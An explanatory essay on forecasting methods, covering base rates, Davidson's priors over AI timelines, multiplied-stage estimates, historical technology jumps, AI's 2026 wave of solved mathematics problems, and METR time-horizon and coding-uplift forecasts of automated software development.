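Davidson then combined the three versions, giving each an initial weight of 30% and leaving 10% for the possibility that AGI is impossible. He updated these weights by Bayes' rule, which reduced the weight of any version that had assigned a high probability to AGI by 2020. The same rule can be applied to different values of *p*. Someone who began with equal confidence in 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1,000 should give them weights of about 7%, 36% and 56% after the failures up to 2020.

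Davidson's central estimate for AGI by 2036 was 8%, with a range from 1% to 18%. By 2100 it was 20%, with a range from 5% to 35%. These 2021 figures cover general AI, not automated software development, and predate most of the recent progress. He also deliberately ignored what AI systems could do.

As a result, his method counts every later year without AGI as one more failure, however much AI improved in that year. With calendar years and *p* = 1/300, having no AGI by the end of 2025 would mean 70 failures, and the chance of AGI in the remaining 11 years would be 1 − 369/380, or about 3%. Davidson's combined estimate falls from 8.0% to 4.6% on the same assumption. He meant forecasters to start from the prior and then add other evidence, such as the enormous improvement in AI between 2021 and 2025, so a forecaster who updates only on the failures is applying only part of his method.

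### Is invention a series of identical trials?

Davidson's formula treats research like repeated throws of a die with an unknown bias. But real inventions build on earlier ones, so nobody could have made AGI in 1957, even by luck. One reader of *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, the version of Epoch AI's guide on the forum LessWrong, objected that there is no clear-cut "first trial" that could have a sensible probability, and called the method useless.

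Davidson's simplest reply is to move the start date. Someone who thinks success was impossible for the first ten years can start counting in 1966. He admits this is crude, because the real chance would have risen gradually instead of jumping from zero.

He also built models in which AGI requires several separate achievements, each with its own first-trial probability. In these models, the yearly chance of AGI starts near zero, rises for some decades and then slowly declines. He set them all to give the same chance of success in the first 100 years. After about 35 years of research, their yearly chances were within a factor of two of the simple version's. For the version with *p* = 1/300, the forecast for 2036 rose from 4.2% with one achievement to 5.4% with two and 6.9% with a hundred, because higher chances in later years had to offset the lower chances in early ones.

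This result depends on assuming only that at least one achievement is still missing. If a forecaster knows that several are missing and that they are independent, the probability falls sharply. Applying Laplace's rule to each one, Davidson gets 20% by 2036 if one is missing, 4% if two are, and 0.8% if three are. In this model, the forecast for three missing achievements is the same even if researchers have already managed 997 out of 1,000, because independence means that those successes are not evidence about the last three. Davidson points to this as a sign of how strong the independence assumption is.

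He finally replies that the trials are just a convenient way to produce a smooth curve of probability over time. He expects that any other reasonable curve based on the same beliefs would change the answer by less than a factor of two, though he grants that his argument is not conclusive. The argument would fail if someone had good reason to expect success in a particular period. He also says the method is less useful when people can measure progress, as they can with the number of transistors on a chip.

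These replies deal fairly well with the shape of the curve. They don't directly answer the complaint about the first trial, but *p* can be put in more concrete terms. When *v* is 1, a first-trial probability of 1/300 amounts to an even chance of success within 299 years, which people can at least debate. The more serious weakness is how little evidence they have for choosing *p*. Moving it within Davidson's preferred range changes the calendar-year forecast sixfold, from 1.5% to 9%, while changing the model rarely even doubles the forecast.

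### Multiplying the stages

Another way to estimate the chance of something unprecedented is to list the steps it requires, estimate the chance of each, and multiply. This method is closer to the inside view because it needs a detailed account of how the invention would come about.

Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders used this method in a 2023 paper, *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*. Their target was AI that could do nearly all human work cheaply, including physical work. They named ten steps and estimated the chance of each by 2043 on the assumption that the earlier ones had happened:

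| Step | Chance |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| They find a way for AI to learn faster than humans do | 40% |
| Running an AI that matches a human worker costs less than $25 an hour | 16% |
| Companies make cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and electricity expands massively | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
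| Delays caused by AI itself do not derail it | 90% |
| Wars do not derail it | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail it | 90% |
| Severe depressions do not derail it | 95% |
| All ten | 0.4% |

Davidson's calculation with *p* = 1/300 gives about 6% for 2021 to 2043, roughly 15 times as much. Some of the gap comes from the definitions, since Davidson's definition of AGI doesn't require robots or widespread use in the economy.

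A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that the argument was "unreasonably conjunctive", meaning that it required too many things to go right separately. The critic gave the example of adding five random numbers, each equally likely to be above or below its average. The total is above its own average half the time, but someone who thought all five numbers had to be above average would put the chance at 0.5<sup>5</sup>, or about 3%. Similarly, very efficient algorithms could make up for a shortage of chips, so AGI might not need good luck at every step.

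Another reader of *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* pointed out that the steps tend to succeed or fail together. Cheaper AI, for example, would give companies a strong reason to build more chip factories. According to the paper, its estimates already allow for this. The 46% for chips and power assumes that the earlier steps succeed, and would otherwise have been much lower.

The defence is arithmetically correct. The chance that A and B both happen is the chance of A times the chance of B given A, however closely they are linked. Suppose two steps each have a 50% chance of success and always succeed or fail together. If the first succeeds, the second is certain to, so the chance that both succeed is 50% × 100%, or 50%. A forecaster who multiplies 50% by 50% gets 25%, which is too low.

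The paper's numbers may not fully follow this rule. One of its authors replied to the critic that the 60% in the first row was for algorithms that could learn nearly any human task "with realistic amounts of time and compute". If researchers had such algorithms, fast learning and affordable computing should be fairly likely, yet the paper assigns them only 40% and 16% in the next two rows, or about 6% together. The author defends the 40% by arguing that the algorithms might not arrive until about 2038, which would leave only a few years for training. That is a fair reason to lower the estimate somewhat, but the paper may still count the same difficulty more than once.

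The derailment rows have a similar problem. If the first five steps have all happened by 2043, no war stopped them, so the chance of avoiding such a war should be close to 100%. The 70% makes sense only if the first five estimates are already conditional on peace.

Yudkowsky explains in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* why people tend to set the later estimates too low even when they know the rule. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination. He gave each a 50% chance, or about 2% overall. By the time Yudkowsky wrote in 2016, Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets gave Trump 74%, and he went on to win the nomination. A candidate who has passed four stages is probably stronger than people thought, and it is hard to allow for that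 in advance.

Yudkowsky adds that forecasters often overlook alternative routes and that people tend to avoid extreme probabilities, so listing more stages drives the product towards zero. The ten estimates in the AGI paper have a geometric mean of about 58%, and their product is 0.4%. If the mean were 80%, the product would be 11%. A reader who can't tell whether a typical step is 58% or 80% likely therefore has little reason to trust either product.

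The Trump example is a single case, chosen after its surprising outcome, so it doesn't show that multiplying stages usually fails. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post quotes a Good Judgment Project participant who recalled that the top forecasters used the technique all the time. Ignoring the stages can be just as misleading, as with the building whose ten small risks together create a 40% chance of delay.

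A forecaster can also make an event look too likely by listing many ways it could happen, as the title *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* suggests. If ten independent routes each have a 10% chance, the chance that at least one of them happens is 1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or 65%. If the true chance of each route is 2%, that chance falls to 18%.

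## When does a base rate stop holding?

Laplace's rule, Davidson's formula and a simple count of past cases all assume that the next case will come from the same process as the earlier ones. That assumption failed badly in chess. Until 1996 no reigning world champion had lost a game to a computer at normal tournament speed, so the base rate was zero. Today a champion has almost no chance against a program running on a phone.

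The programs didn't have to improve suddenly for this to happen. According to AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), the rating of the best program on one long-running list never jumped by more than ten years' worth of progress between 1984 and 2018. If a program's rating is *d* points above its opponent's, its expected score per game, counting a draw as half a win, is

1 ÷ (1 + 10<sup>−*d*/400</sup>)

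A program 400 points behind should therefore score about 9%, and one 400 points ahead about 91%. People could estimate from the ratings when the programs would catch up, but not from a count of the champions' past defeats. So a base rate can fail when progress jumps or when steady progress crosses a threshold.

### How often does technology jump?

AI Impacts tried to count the jumps, which it calls *discontinuities*, and measured each one in years of earlier progress. Suppose a performance measure had been rising by 2 a year, stood at 600 five years ago, and is now 800. At the old rate, that rise of 200 would have taken 100 years. It took 5, so the jump is worth 95 years. AI Impacts called a jump "large" if it was worth at least 100 years, and "robust" if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new point plainly departed from it.

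The researchers examined 38 trends and found 88 jumps of more than ten years' progress. Of these, 39 were large, and 14 were both large and robust. Ten events caused those 14 jumps, including the first nuclear weapons, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic and the Pyramid of Djoser. Twelve of the 38 trends (32%) had at least one large, robust jump, but the researchers had chosen trends they suspected had jumps, so they treat their figures as a loose upper limit for technology in general. Even in these trends, an average of only 1.4% of new data points were large, robust jumps.

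Some famous breakthroughs are not among the jumps. Penicillin did not put American syphilis deaths ten years ahead of their earlier trend, and AlexNet, the neural network that set off the deep-learning boom in 2012, did not put image recognition ten years ahead of its trend over the previous two years.

Most of the jumps, 73 of the 88, were in single features of a product, such as the size of a ship or the height of a building. Only two were in the six trends that measured how well a product did its main job, such as the amount of cotton a worker could gin in a day. A determined engineer can make one feature extreme without making the product more useful. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) gives the example of the steamship *Great Eastern*, which weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship but apparently never filled its cargo holds. Its jump in size amounts to about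 400 years of progress if one assumes ships had been growing exponentially, but only 11 to 13 years if one assumes their growth had been speeding up in the way the navy's ships suggest.

Because AI Impacts went looking for jumps, it could not say how common they are. The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to find out using 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list that was not compiled with jumps in mind. He read about each one and judged that 19 had a jump, 13 might have had one and 18 probably had not. He called 12 of the jumps "big" (24% of the list). He guessed that about a third of these would pass AI Impacts' test for large and robust jumps, leaving 4 out of 50, or 8%. The guess has some support, since AI Impacts had studied eight of his technologies and found large, robust jumps in three.

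Sempere's 24% and AI Impacts' 32% are estimates of different things. AI Impacts started with suspected jumps and used historical data to check how many were real. Sempere started with technologies in general and judged for himself how many had jumped, without measuring. His sample is better for estimating a base rate, while AI Impacts' measurements are better for deciding whether a particular jump happened.

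Sempere left out printing because of its very long history, and found that the other big jumps came an average of 88 years after the technology began, or after 1750 for older technologies. That implies a chance of about 1% a year, or roughly 10% over ten years, for a technology that will jump at some point. If only about a tenth of technologies ever make a large, robust jump, the chance for a technology chosen at random is about 0.1% a year, or roughly 1% over ten years. Sempere warned that turning waiting times into yearly chances is crude, and that his figures might apply only while people do the research.

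Progress after a jump varies just as much. The Egyptians built five record-breaking pyramids in about a century, and then nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years. But after physicists found a new family of superconductors in 1986, the record temperature for superconduction began rising by 5.7 degrees a year, up from 0.4. So the first few cases after a base rate stops holding don't show whether the new rate will last.

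### How far ahead can a forecaster extend a trend?

If large jumps are rare, forecasters should usually do well by extending a measured trend, as they did in Mullins's study. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) worked out how large the errors in such forecasts should be. They assumed that the logarithm of a technology's cost follows a *random walk with drift*, changing each year by a fixed amount (the drift) plus a random shock. The shocks are permanent, so an unusually large fall in cost one year lowers the expected cost in every later year, and forecast errors build up over time.

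A forecaster estimates the drift by averaging the last *m* yearly changes, then extends it τ years into the future. If the yearly shocks have variance *K*<sup>2</sup>, the forecast can go wrong in two ways:

- The future shocks add up. Over τ years their combined variance is τ × *K*<sup>2</sup>.
- The estimated drift is slightly wrong. An average of *m* changes has variance *K*<sup>2</sup>/*m*, and the forecaster repeats the same mistake every year. After τ years the error is τ times as large, so its variance is τ<sup>2</sup> × *K*<sup>2</sup>/*m*.

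The total error variance is therefore

*K*<sup>2</sup> × (τ + τ<sup>2</sup>/*m*)

The second term overtakes the first when τ is greater than *m*. In other words, once a forecast looks further ahead than the record goes back, most of the uncertainty is about the trend itself. The following figures assume that *K* is known and equals 0.1, meaning that costs typically stray about 10% from the trend each year:

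| Years ahead | Typical error with 5 past changes | Typical error with 20 past changes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | a factor of 1.4 | a factor of 1.3 |
| 10 | a factor of 1.7 | a factor of 1.5 |
| 20 | a factor of 2.7 | a factor of 1.9 |

Farmer and Lafond tested their model on 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, chemicals and beer. They made 6,391 forecasts as if from various past dates, each using only five yearly changes and reaching no more than 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the length of the forecast much as the model predicted, once they had allowed for good and bad years tending to come in runs. Some trends changed abruptly, but not often or severely enough to make forecasting useless.

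However, Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs were not clearly falling, including nuclear electricity, whose cost had risen. They wanted to study improving technologies, but someone in 1960 could not have known that nuclear power would not be one of them. A forecaster can therefore learn more from their results about how fast an improving technology will improve than about which new technologies will improve at all.

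They also found that costs that fell faster strayed further from their trend. On their fitted line, a cost with a drift of 10% a year has yearly shocks of about 0.1, and one with a drift of 50% has shocks of about 0.4. This matters for trends that are both fast and short, such as those in AI coding.

Over shorter periods, progress can be very uneven. In *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026) used 1.74 million catalogue records of electronic components to track the best products on sale for 29 specifications, such as memory speed. They counted an improvement of more than about 26% from one observed year to the next as an advance, and 49 of the 63 bursts of advances (78%) lasted a single year. These advances are much smaller than AI Impacts' jumps and can fit within a long-run trend, but they make it hard to predict the year of the next improvement.

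M'Hamdi and Jeong then tried to predict the years in which each of 204 specifications would advance. One model used four facts about a specification's past progress. A second model added 20 more about the products on sale and the companies making them. The extra information made the forecasts worse in 15 of 19 test years. When the second model put the chance of an advance at 20% to 30%, an advance happened only 10.7% of the time, almost exactly the average for all cases.

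The models look even weaker when judged by their Brier scores. On the 0-to-1 version of the scale, where lower is better, the simpler model scored 0.0980 and the larger one 0.1048. Someone who had given every case the average chance of 10.9% would have scored about 0.0975, better than either model, although nobody knew that average beforehand.

This result supports the outside view, but it doesn't show that details never help. The earliest tests used as few as 55 past cases, which is very few for 24 facts, and the catalogues did not record prices or sales. A forecaster who wants to depart from a base rate still needs evidence that the extra details predict the outcome, because plausible details can make a forecast worse.

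### Mathematics in 2026

The base rate of progress in mathematics looked unusually secure. For decades, the number of mathematicians changed slowly, and they solved famous problems one at a time. In December 2026, *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the previous six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The earlier record for a single year was four. The results included a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic obtained in November with the company's internal Claude models.

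If mathematicians resolved fewer than 32 of these problems in the 34 years from 1992 to 2025, their rate was at most 0.91 a year. At that rate, a forecaster would have expected fewer than 0.46 resolutions in six months. The actual number was at least 70 times that. The yearly chance of 1 in 170 that Davidson took from mathematical conjectures gives an even lower six-month forecast, about 0.3 resolutions for a hundred problems.

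Bad luck can't explain a miss that large. If problems were solved independently at the old rate, the chance of exactly 32 solutions in six months would be about 1 in 10<sup>46</sup>. Even at the record pace of four a year, the expected number would be only two. The calculation shows only that the old process had stopped, since a forecaster should have doubted the model long before believing in such an unlikely coincidence.

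The old rate had depended on how many years able people could spend on each problem, which was no longer the main limit once a model could do the work. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that on 6 October OpenAI released 372 results after giving its model about 4,000 open problems. OpenAI counted 63% of the results as full solutions and another 27% as solutions to special cases. The paper puts the computing cost very roughly at $100 to $1,000 per result. If the failed attempts cost as much as the successful ones, each result cost perhaps $1,000 to $11,000 in total, and the upper end is about a month's salary for a professor.

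Only a minority of AI's results were counterexamples, which might have been a special and easily exhausted kind of result. Leech and colleagues found that counterexamples made up 21% of OpenAI's release. djbinder found that they made up about a fifth of AI results on the 300 most-discussed problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade.

A long average adjusts slowly to a change like this. Adding the new half-year to the old record raises the rate from 0.91 to only about 1.8 problems a year, although the current pace is 64 a year. The current pace isn't a safe base rate either, because at most 68 of the hundred problems are still open and the easier ones were probably solved first. Even at best, the pace can't last much more than a year on that list. A forecaster in December 2026 has good reason to discard the old rate, but only six months of data for choosing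 a new one.

### Were there signs in advance?

There were warning signs before some of the older jumps. Grace argues that people could plausibly have predicted intercontinental missiles. Before 1957, the fastest way to carry a weapon across the Atlantic was by plane. Rocket speeds were rising more quickly than plane speeds, but no rocket could fly far enough. A *ballistic* missile is unpowered for most of its flight, like a thrown stone, so to cross the ocean it must travel at about 7,000 knots, many times the speed of contemporary planes. The first missile with enough range was therefore bound to break the speed record by a huge margin, even though rockets had been improving gradually.

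The first non-stop transatlantic flight followed the same pattern. In 1903 the Wright brothers' plane was already about as fast as an ocean liner but could fly only a few hundred feet. Planes improved for 16 years without affecting the record for crossing the Atlantic, then broke it at about four times the speed of the fastest liner. In both cases, people who watched only the record, and not the rival technology still below the threshold, would have had no warning.

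AI in mathematics was a rival of this kind. It could get much better at school and competition problems without adding to the count of famous problems solved. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, which introduced a set of unsolved problems for testing AI, reported that AI still struggled with high-school mathematics in mid-2024 but was solving problems designed for top experts by the end of 2025. Epoch AI thought it likely that AI would soon solve problems that no human had solved, and noted that it had already solved several of those left by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

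These smaller problems were a useful early sign, but hard to interpret. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), the keeper of a website on Erdős problems changed 111 of them from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025. Some had been solved years before, and the site's growing audience drew attention to problems that few people had tried. A rising count could therefore reflect better bookkeeping or more human effort, as well as better AI. Epoch AI had a similar doubt about the first AI solutions, because nobody knew how hard people had tried to solve those problems.

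Such signs may look clear only because we know what happened next, and there is some evidence for this. Before the wave of results, Epoch AI published an interview with the mathematician Daniel Litt under a headline suggesting that AI's mathematical abilities could stay uneven for a long time, though AI had already won olympiad gold medals and helped to solve a few open problems. In August 2026, Quanta Magazine reported that mathematicians were still trying to work out what the Erdős results meant for the rest of the subject. Two months later, Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collected mathematicians' responses to OpenAI's release. Tim Santens wrote that he had thought one of the results was "complete science fiction".

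But Epoch AI wrote its warning beforehand, so hindsight can't be the whole explanation. People who followed the tests could see the direction of the change, even if many specialists didn't expect it. Its size was much harder to foresee. Epoch AI said that AI would probably solve some unsolved problems soon, which is a much weaker claim than predicting that it would solve 32 of the best-known hundred in six months.

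Bayes' rule suggests a stricter test of whether the same signs also appear when a base rate continues to hold. They sometimes do. AI came to match radiologists at reading some kinds of images, but hospitals kept hiring radiologists. Penicillin was a great advance in basic science, but the trend in syphilis deaths did not jump. Some jumps also came with little warning. The *Great Eastern*, for example, was apparently built because one engineer thought it a good idea. Nobody has counted how often each sign comes before a break and how often it is a false alarm, so the signs' likelihood ratios are unknown.

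Still, one reason to take the signs in mathematics more seriously than those in radiology is that the tests of AI measured almost the same thing as the outcome. A system that writes a correct proof has solved the problem. In a hospital, reading an image correctly is only part of the work, and doctors, patients and regulators all affect what happens next. When the outcome depends on little besides passing the test, rising test scores are better evidence that a base rate will stop holding.

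The case is also more consistent than it might seem with an older view that large jumps in AI are unlikely. AI Impacts once put the default chance of such a jump quite low and was unconvinced by the arguments for treating advanced AI as an exception, though it didn't rule them out. AI's mathematical ability may have improved quickly but without any jump, as chess programs did. The number of famous problems solved could still rise sharply once that ability reached the level they required. Expecting smooth progress in AI is therefore not enough reason to assume that the things it affects will change smoothly.

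A forecaster can account for a possible break in the base rate without being sure it will happen. Suppose that at the start of 2026 someone had given a 10% chance to a wave in which AI resolved about 32 of the hundred problems within six months, and a 90% chance to the old rate continuing. The expected number would have been 0.9 × 0.46 + 0.1 × 32, or about 3.6, roughly eight times the number expected at the old rate. The most likely number would still have been zero, so a forecaster asked only for a best guess would have predicted nothing unusual, despite seeing a 10% chance of the largest change in the history of the subject.

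## What is predicted about AI and software development, and how are the forecasts made?

People who predict that AI will automate software development may mean that it will write most code, complete long tasks alone, greatly speed up engineers, make them dispensable, or reduce their employment. Each of these claims needs different evidence, and a forecaster can be right about some and wrong about others.

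### Five claims and what would settle them

According to Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, expected AI to write 90% of code by some point between June and September 2025, and perhaps essentially all of it by around March 2026. Companies can check this forecast by counting the lines of code that AI wrote, but that count is a poor guide to productivity. In autumn 2025, Anthropic's employees reported that AI made them only 20–40% faster, although it probably wrote most of the code they kept.

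*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) revisits a forecast Cotra made in January 2026. She had expected that by the end of the year the best AI would succeed about half the time at software tasks that take a human engineer 24 hours, with a likely range of 15 to 40 hours. By early March she considered this much too conservative. Tests on tasks of known length can settle such a forecast, at least for the kinds of task they include.

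Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research expected that by early 2027 AI would perhaps make research engineers at the leading AI companies about twice as fast. Researchers could check this with a trial that randomly chooses which tasks engineers do with AI and times every task. Engineers who find AI most useful are less willing to take part because they would have to do some of the work without it. A trial may therefore underestimate the gain.

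The most explicit forecasts that engineers will become dispensable come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that predicts when the *Automated Coder* will arrive. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines this as an AI good enough that the leading AI company, if forced to choose, would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In August 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder was November 2027, and Eli Lifland's was January 2030. Companies are unlikely to face that choice, so outsiders would need indirect evidence, such as a company whose software development did not slow down when its engineers moved to other work.

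This definition is also weaker than "dispensable" suggests. Suppose a company's engineers could produce 1 unit of software without AI, its AI could produce 3 without them, and together they could produce 10. The company would rather lose the engineers than the AI, but losing the engineers would still cut its output by 70%.

The official American projection, by contrast, is that employment of software developers will grow 10% by 2035. Employment figures will settle whether that is right, but they won't show how much of any change is due to AI. The AI Futures Project's nearest forecast is a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. This is a forecast of what AI will be able to do, and the history of radiology shows that such forecasts can reveal little about hiring.

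### Anthropic's "powerful AI"

Anthropic made a broader forecast in March 2025, when it told the White House that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. Such AI would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Amodei wrote in an essay that it could also work alone for days or weeks, and that its owners could run millions of copies at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.

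Greenblatt turned this into a testable forecast. He took "powerful AI" to mean AI that could do AI research and development almost entirely on its own, do nearly all the remote work of a typical scientific research organisation, and automate the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely. He would consider the forecast clearly wrong if AI was obviously incapable of these things at the start of July 2027.

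Anthropic didn't give a probability, so Greenblatt assumed about 50%. His own estimate, in autumn 2025, was 6%. The arrival of powerful AI would therefore be stronger evidence than its failure to arrive. If it arrives, Bayes' rule shifts the odds towards Anthropic's view by a factor of about 8 (0.5 ÷ 0.06). If it doesn't, an outcome Greenblatt considered 94% likely and Anthropic is assumed to have considered 50% likely, the odds shift towards Greenblatt's view by a factor of only 1.9 (0.94 ÷ 0.5).

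Greenblatt also worked backwards from powerful AI in March 2027 to see what smooth progress towards it would look like. He took the timeline of *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed scenario in which AI takes over coding and then AI research during 2027, and compressed it to 60% of its length. On that schedule, research engineers would be 1.8 times as fast by March 2026, almost 3 times by June and 5 times by September, and AI would do virtually all research engineering by December. People can use these intermediate dates to judge the forecast before its deadline.

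### How METR measures a time horizon

Many of these forecasts rely on the *time horizon*, a measure introduced in March 2025 by METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley. An AI's 50% time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled human.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that the task set METR used until May 2026 had 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering. Each task came with written instructions and a program that scored the result. METR hired professionals and timed their attempts, usually about four per task. It then took the geometric mean of the successful times, which one very slow person affects less than an ordinary average. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid measurement and used an expert's estimate instead.

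Each AI then attempted the same tasks several times. METR fitted a curve to the AI's successes and failures:

ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) = α − β × log<sub>2</sub>(*t*)

Here *p* is the AI's chance of success on a task that takes a human *t* minutes. The number α is higher for a more capable AI, and β measures how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. When *p* is 50%, the left side is zero, so the horizon is 2<sup>α/β</sup> minutes.

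For example, if α is 3.6 and β is 0.6, the 50% horizon is 2<sup>6</sup>, or 64 minutes. On the same curve, the AI has a 24% chance of completing a four-hour task. Its 80% horizon, the length of task it completes four times out of five, is about 13 minutes. A manager who needs reliable work would therefore have to give it tasks much shorter than 64 minutes.

The horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, not by how long an AI works on them. AI usually finishes the tasks it can do several times faster than a person. Its chance of success also varies among tasks at the horizon length, rather than being 50% for each one. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and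 had mixed results on the rest.

METR timed people who were new to each problem, so a two-hour task would take a new employee or freelance contractor two hours. Someone who already knew the project might need much less time. Most jobs also involve other people and goals that a program can't score. The AI performed substantially worse when METR had people judge its work as a whole.

### How reliable is the trend?

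On METR's chart, the horizon has grown exponentially, doubling about every seven months between 2019 and 2025 and about every four months in more recent data. Nguyen and Fithian show that multiplying task length by the same factor does not always add the same difficulty for AI, though they do not dispute the exponential growth. They estimate from the data how difficulty rises with the time a task takes humans, instead of assuming a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Difficulty barely rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, so going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

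This matters for forecasts because the next stretch of tasks could also be unusually easy or hard. The older tasks went up to only about 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that longer ones would follow the same trend. METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title includes the phrase "getting harder to measure".

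*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how much the trend depends on the human timings, allowing for failed attempts, small numbers of attempts and tasks with only estimated times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but counting the failed human attempts raised the horizons themselves by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

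The doubling time is more robust because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount shifts the line up or down without changing its slope. A factor of 2.3 is about 1.2 doublings, so at 3.6 months per doubling it would shift a forecast by a little over four months. An error that grows with task length is more serious because it could make the doubling time itself wrong. This could happen, for example, if METR had used stronger engineers to time the harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test this.

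The data on long tasks were particularly thin. METR (2026) reported in January that only 5 of its 31 long tasks had measured human times. In early March, it corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered recent horizons by up to 20%, and put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Later that month METR (2026) warned that results were becoming more sensitive to analytical choices because the best models could now do most of the tasks.

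Even perfect measurements of past progress would not determine what happens next. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four plausible curves to METR's data. The curves fitted about equally well but gave very different forecasts.

Nathan Witkin, who wrote the critique *Against the METR Graph*, raised a more basic objection in a reply at Transformer. He pointed out that similar trends on other tests are not independent confirmation, because many of those tests also use guessed human times and unrealistic tasks, and AI companies train their models to do well on them. This is a good reason not to count each similar chart as separate evidence, but a weaker reason to doubt that AI has become much better at coding, since the errors would have to be very large to explain that improvement away.

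### From a time horizon to a date

A simple forecast needs the current horizon, the horizon that would amount to automation, and the doubling time. Suppose the best AI has a horizon of 40 hours in December 2026 and automation requires a horizon of 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work. The horizon must then grow fiftyfold, which takes log<sub>2</sub>(50), or about 5.6, doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, this takes about 20 months, until August 2028.

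The answer depends heavily on the last two numbers. The table shows how many months the same calculation gives with other values:

| Required horizon | Doublings from 40 hours | Months at 3.6 months per doubling | Months at 4.5 | Months at 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 working month (167 hours) | 2.1 | 7 | 9 | 14 |
| 1 working year (2,000 hours) | 5.6 | 20 | 25 | 40 |
| 10 working years (20,000 hours) | 9.0 | 32 | 40 | 63 |
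| 100 working years (200,000 hours) | 12.3 | 44 | 55 | 86 |

A tenfold increase in the required horizon adds only 3.3 doublings, or about a year at the fastest rate, but forecasters have disagreed by much more than a factor of ten. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) separately estimated the horizon an AI would need on METR's kind of task before it could do all of an AI company's coding. Jurkovic's median was a month and a half, and Lifland's was ten years, with an 80% range from one month to 1,200 years.

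The forecast also depends on the required success rate. If that rate is 80%, and the 80% horizon is a fifth as long as the 50% horizon, the starting point falls from 40 hours to 8. Reaching the target then takes another 2.3 doublings, or about eight more months.

The doubling time might also change. Lifland and Jurkovic gave substantial weight to *superexponential* growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before. Their reasoning was that an AI able to plan, notice its mistakes and correct them over a month might need few new skills to do the same over two months. In their model each doubling takes 10% less time. If the first takes 3.6 months, the total time for any number of doublings can never exceed

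3.6 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9<sup>2</sup> + …) = 3.6 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 36 months

The horizon would therefore become infinite within three years, by which time the measure must have stopped being useful. The assumption affects distant targets much more than nearby ones. It cuts the wait for a 2,000-hour horizon from 20 months to 16, and for a 200,000-hour horizon from 44 months to 26.

### Coding uplift and revenue

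The AI Futures Project uses a more elaborate model than this calculation. It first estimates how much *effective compute* an Automated Coder would need, meaning computing power multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. It then simulates when a company could reach that amount, allowing for AI's own contribution to the research. Until 2026 the project used the time horizon to set the required amount. Its forecasters came to see two large weaknesses in this method: nobody knows which horizon, if any finite one, corresponds to an Automated Coder, and the forecast date depends too much on whether growth is superexponential, which is disputed.

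By August 2026 the project had added two other methods. Its favourite uses *coding uplift*, which is how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the forecasters extrapolate the amount above 1:

months until the Automated Coder = doubling time × log<sub>2</sub>((required uplift − 1) ÷ (current uplift − 1))

Kokotajlo's median inputs were a current uplift of 2, a required uplift of 20 and a doubling time of 5 months. The uplift minus 1 must grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Starting from August 2026, that gives May 2028. His overall median was six months earlier because it combines several methods.

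The date depends less on the required uplift here than on the required horizon in the other method. The required uplift is 32 in the project's full model, and using that figure instead of 20 would delay the date by only about three and a half months. The current uplift affects the date more, and estimates of it vary widely. In a study by METR, engineers were between 1.04 and 1.2 times as fast with AI, though METR thought these figures were too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Anthropic's employees reported an average uplift of 4 in an internal survey in April 2026. With the other inputs unchanged, a current uplift of 1.2 gives a date in spring 2029, and one of 4 gives autumn 2027.

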